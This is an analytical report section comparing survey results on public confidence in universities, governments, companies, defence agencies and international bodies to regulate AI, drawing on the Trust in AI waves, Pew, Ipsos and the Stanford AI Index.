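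## Which institutions people trust to regulate AI

People have more confidence in universities and the armed forces to regulate AI than in their own governments. In the 2023 wave, 79% had at least moderate confidence that universities and research institutions would regulate and govern AI in the public's best interests, compared with 64% for governments. These results don't show that people want universities to regulate AI, because the surveys never offered that option. In the same wave, 67% wanted regulation by the government or existing regulators.

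| At least moderate confidence to regulate | 2020 (Australia) | 2021 (5 countries) | 2023 (17 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| Security and defence agencies | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| International research organisations | 63% | – | 76% |
| International bodies such as the UN | 61% | – | 74% |
| Existing regulatory agencies | 70% | 63% | 72% |
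| National government | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| Technology companies | 55% | 54% | 66% |
| Commercial organisations | 52% | 56% | 60% |

Between the 2021 and 2023 reports, confidence rose in every institution that both covered. The 2023 report added twelve countries, including India, China and others where people tend to trust institutions more, which could explain the rise.

### How much "moderate" confidence counts for

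Each figure includes many people with only "moderate" confidence. In 2023, 47% of respondents had high or complete confidence in universities to regulate AI, and 34% had that much confidence in their government. Universities rank ahead of governments whether or not moderate confidence is counted.

Gillespie and colleagues count neutral answers about current laws as negative. If they did the same with "moderate", the middle answer on the confidence scale, they would report that about two-thirds of people lack high confidence in their government to regulate AI, rather than that 64% are confident. Treating the two answers differently is partly justified, because "moderate confidence" means having some confidence, while "neutral" doesn't mean agreeing a little. But people with no real opinion may choose either.

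The cut-off can also change the ranking. In the University of Queensland's article on the 2020 survey, the researchers wrote that "over 68 per cent" of Australians had moderate to high confidence in the federal government and regulatory agencies. The detailed results from Lockey and colleagues show 68% for the government and 70% for the agencies. But more Australians had high or complete confidence in the government (32%) than in the agencies (29%).

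The agencies did better on the looser measure because 41% of Australians had moderate confidence in them, the largest middle group of any institution listed. Many people may not know what these agencies do. In the two later waves, confidence in agencies was five and eight points higher than confidence in governments. This gap is useful to know because, from 2023, the question about who should regulate AI combined agencies and governments in a single option.

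The 2020 list also included "independent, government-funded bodies", the closest match to a dedicated AI regulator. Of the Australians surveyed, 72% had at least moderate confidence in them, including 34% with high or complete confidence. Australians had only slightly more confidence in these bodies than in the federal government.

### Using AI well and regulating it well

The 2020 survey is the best evidence on whether people distinguish between developing AI and regulating it, because the same Australians rated institutions on both.

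| High or complete confidence (Australia, 2020) | To develop and use AI | To regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 55% | 45% |
| Technology companies | 34% | 25% |
| Commercial organisations | 24% | 19% |
| Federal government | 28% | 32% |
| State government | 27% | 28% |

Lockey and colleagues found that people generally had less confidence in institutions to regulate AI than to develop and use it. The federal government was an exception. Confidence in it was six points lower than in technology companies for developing and using AI, but seven points higher for regulating it. This makes sense, since a technology company that regulated AI would be judging its own products.

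The 2025 results cover only confidence in institutions to develop and use AI. In that wave, 84% of people in emerging economies and 64% in advanced economies had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 65% and 58% for governments. The 2025 report has no evidence on whether people also trust technology companies more than governments to *regulate* AI. That may be true in some countries, but the 2023 averages for regulating AI were almost equal (66% and 64%).

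Confidence in governments also varies widely between countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% to 90% of people in Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI. In thirteen other countries, including the United States, Japan, Italy and Argentina, 50% to 67% had low confidence. Americans answered during the change of administration after the 2024 election, so it is unclear which government they had in mind.

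### Why universities and the armed forces come first

Universities and armed forces have an advantage because they don't normally regulate AI, so people haven't seen them fail at it. With no record to judge, respondents may have been rating how much they respect these institutions in general.

People may also think that universities have better motives. Lockey and colleagues suggest that perceived motives help explain the low confidence in companies, because 76% of Australians agreed that companies innovate with AI for financial gain and only 35% agreed that they do so to benefit society. But the figures for government were not much better, at 67% and 44%. The researchers didn't ask about the motives of universities or the armed forces.

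To increase trust, the researchers propose that less trusted institutions work with more trusted ones. In 2020 they suggested that governments and AI companies collaborate with universities, and in 2025 they repeated the suggestion for AI development. Universities could also help with regulation, for example by testing AI systems or advising on technical standards. A public authority would still have to enforce the rules, because universities cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a product.

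It is also uncertain whether working with a university would make a government more trusted. The university might lose trust instead, especially if it also took money from the companies being regulated. Universities often take money from business, as in KPMG's funding of these surveys. Researchers could test this by asking half of a sample about regulation by the government alone, and the other half about regulation by the government with independent university experts.

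The high rating for defence agencies is a good reason not to use the ranking to guide policy. Armed forces use AI themselves and do much of their work in secret, so they would be a strange choice to regulate hiring software or medical tools. Respondents may have been thinking of threats such as cyberattacks, where a role for these agencies makes more sense.

### Wanting government to regulate without trusting it

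In the 2020 results from Lockey and colleagues, 66% of Australians wanted the government to regulate AI, but 30% had little or no confidence in the federal government to do so.

These averages don't show whether the same people held both views. In Australia, the two groups could have been entirely different people, since 66 and 30 add up to less than 100. In the 2023 British results, at least 14% of people must have held both views (69 + 45 − 100). Lukewarm support was probably more common. At least 34% of Australians in 2020 wanted the government to regulate AI but didn't have high confidence in it (66 − 32).

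Someone might hold both views because they think the government would regulate AI badly but companies would do it worse. In 2020, 43% of Australians had little or no confidence in technology companies to regulate AI, and 45% had little or no confidence in commercial organisations to do so. Others may think that only an elected government has the right to make binding rules, whether or not it is competent. Still others may distrust the current ministers but expect civil servants and courts to do most of the regulating.

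These reasons would call for different responses. Hiring more technical experts might reassure someone who doubts the government's competence, while someone who distrusts ministers might prefer a regulator that ministers can't overrule. The surveys didn't include a question about people's reasons. Low confidence in government is weak evidence that people want less regulation, because many who doubt the government may still prefer it to the alternatives.

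### Trust in one's own country, the EU, the United States and China

Other surveys are now the best sources for recent figures on whom people trust to regulate AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April, and counted people as trusting a regulator if they had "a lot of" or "some" trust in it (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025).

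| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

These figures are medians across the countries surveyed. People's trust in their own country varied most, from 22% in Greece to 89% in India in Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. In India, 71% had "a lot of" trust. A tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated Indians' satisfaction with AI law in the Trust in AI surveys, but it is less likely to explain India's result here, because Pew asked people how much trust they had.

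Many people outside the European Union also trust it to regulate AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 48% did so in non-member countries, compared with 54% in the nine member states surveyed. This may make it easier for other governments to copy parts of the EU's AI Act. The news site IT-Online reported that, within the EU, trust was highest in Germany and the Netherlands and lowest in Greece and Italy.

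The polling company Ipsos found a similar level of trust in governments. In *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48% trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe. Ipsos concludes that people are more likely to trust governments than businesses on AI, but the two questions were about different tasks, and trust in companies to regulate AI could be higher or lower than 48%.

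Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, part of the AI Index, gives the same 54% average for trust in government. This is probably not separate evidence, because the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on data from Ipsos, Pew and the Trust in AI surveys. It adds results for individual countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 76% of Indonesians and 81% of Singaporeans.

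In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, both higher than the 31% for the American public as a whole in the Stanford figures. The wording may partly explain the difference. Pew asked about trust in the country, which could include its courts, agencies and state governments, while the Stanford figures came from a question about the government.

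The same difference may help explain the results for South Africa. About two-thirds or more of South Africans told Pew that they trusted their country to regulate AI, but in the 2023 Trust in AI wave, 52% had little or no confidence in their government. South Africa also formed a new coalition government in 2024, between the two surveys, which may have changed some people's minds.

The surveys asked different questions, offered different answer options and covered different countries, so the difference between the 64% with at least moderate confidence in their government in 2023 and the 54–55% in the newer polls is not evidence that trust has fallen. The surveys show that just over half of people in a typical country have some trust in their own authorities to regulate AI, and that this share varies enormously between countries.

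### Trust in AI regulation or in government generally

Much of this variation may have little to do with AI. The correlation between general trust in government and confidence in it to regulate AI was .62 in the 2021 wave and .82 in 2023. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation the two answers have in common, 38% in 2021 and 67% in 2023.

The correlation may have risen because the 2023 wave included countries with very different levels of trust in government, and a wider spread of answers usually raises a correlation. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people's views of AI regulation became more political. Still, a correlation of .82 is high enough to suggest that many people based their answers about AI regulation on their general opinion of the government.

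Pew Research Center also found that, in most of the countries it surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. The gap between Republicans and Democrats fits this pattern, since the United States had a Republican president in 2025. If party loyalty explains the gap, the gap could reverse under a Democratic president without any change in AI law.

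In 19 of the countries in Pew's survey, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the gap was 35 percentage points. Excited people may see fewer risks, or people who expect good regulation may feel more comfortable being excited about AI.

People can still reasonably base their answers on general trust. Someone who thinks their government is corrupt or incompetent has good reason to expect it to regulate AI badly. In the 2020 Australian survey, people also rated the same institution differently for different tasks. But if confidence in AI regulation mostly follows general trust, a new AI law or agency may do little to raise that confidence, while an election could change it quickly.

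Researchers could check whether the question about AI regulation mainly measures trust in government by asking the same people how much they trust the government to regulate medicines, food and AI. Nearly identical answers would suggest that it does. If people trusted the government much less on AI, that would be better evidence of a problem that AI policy could fix.
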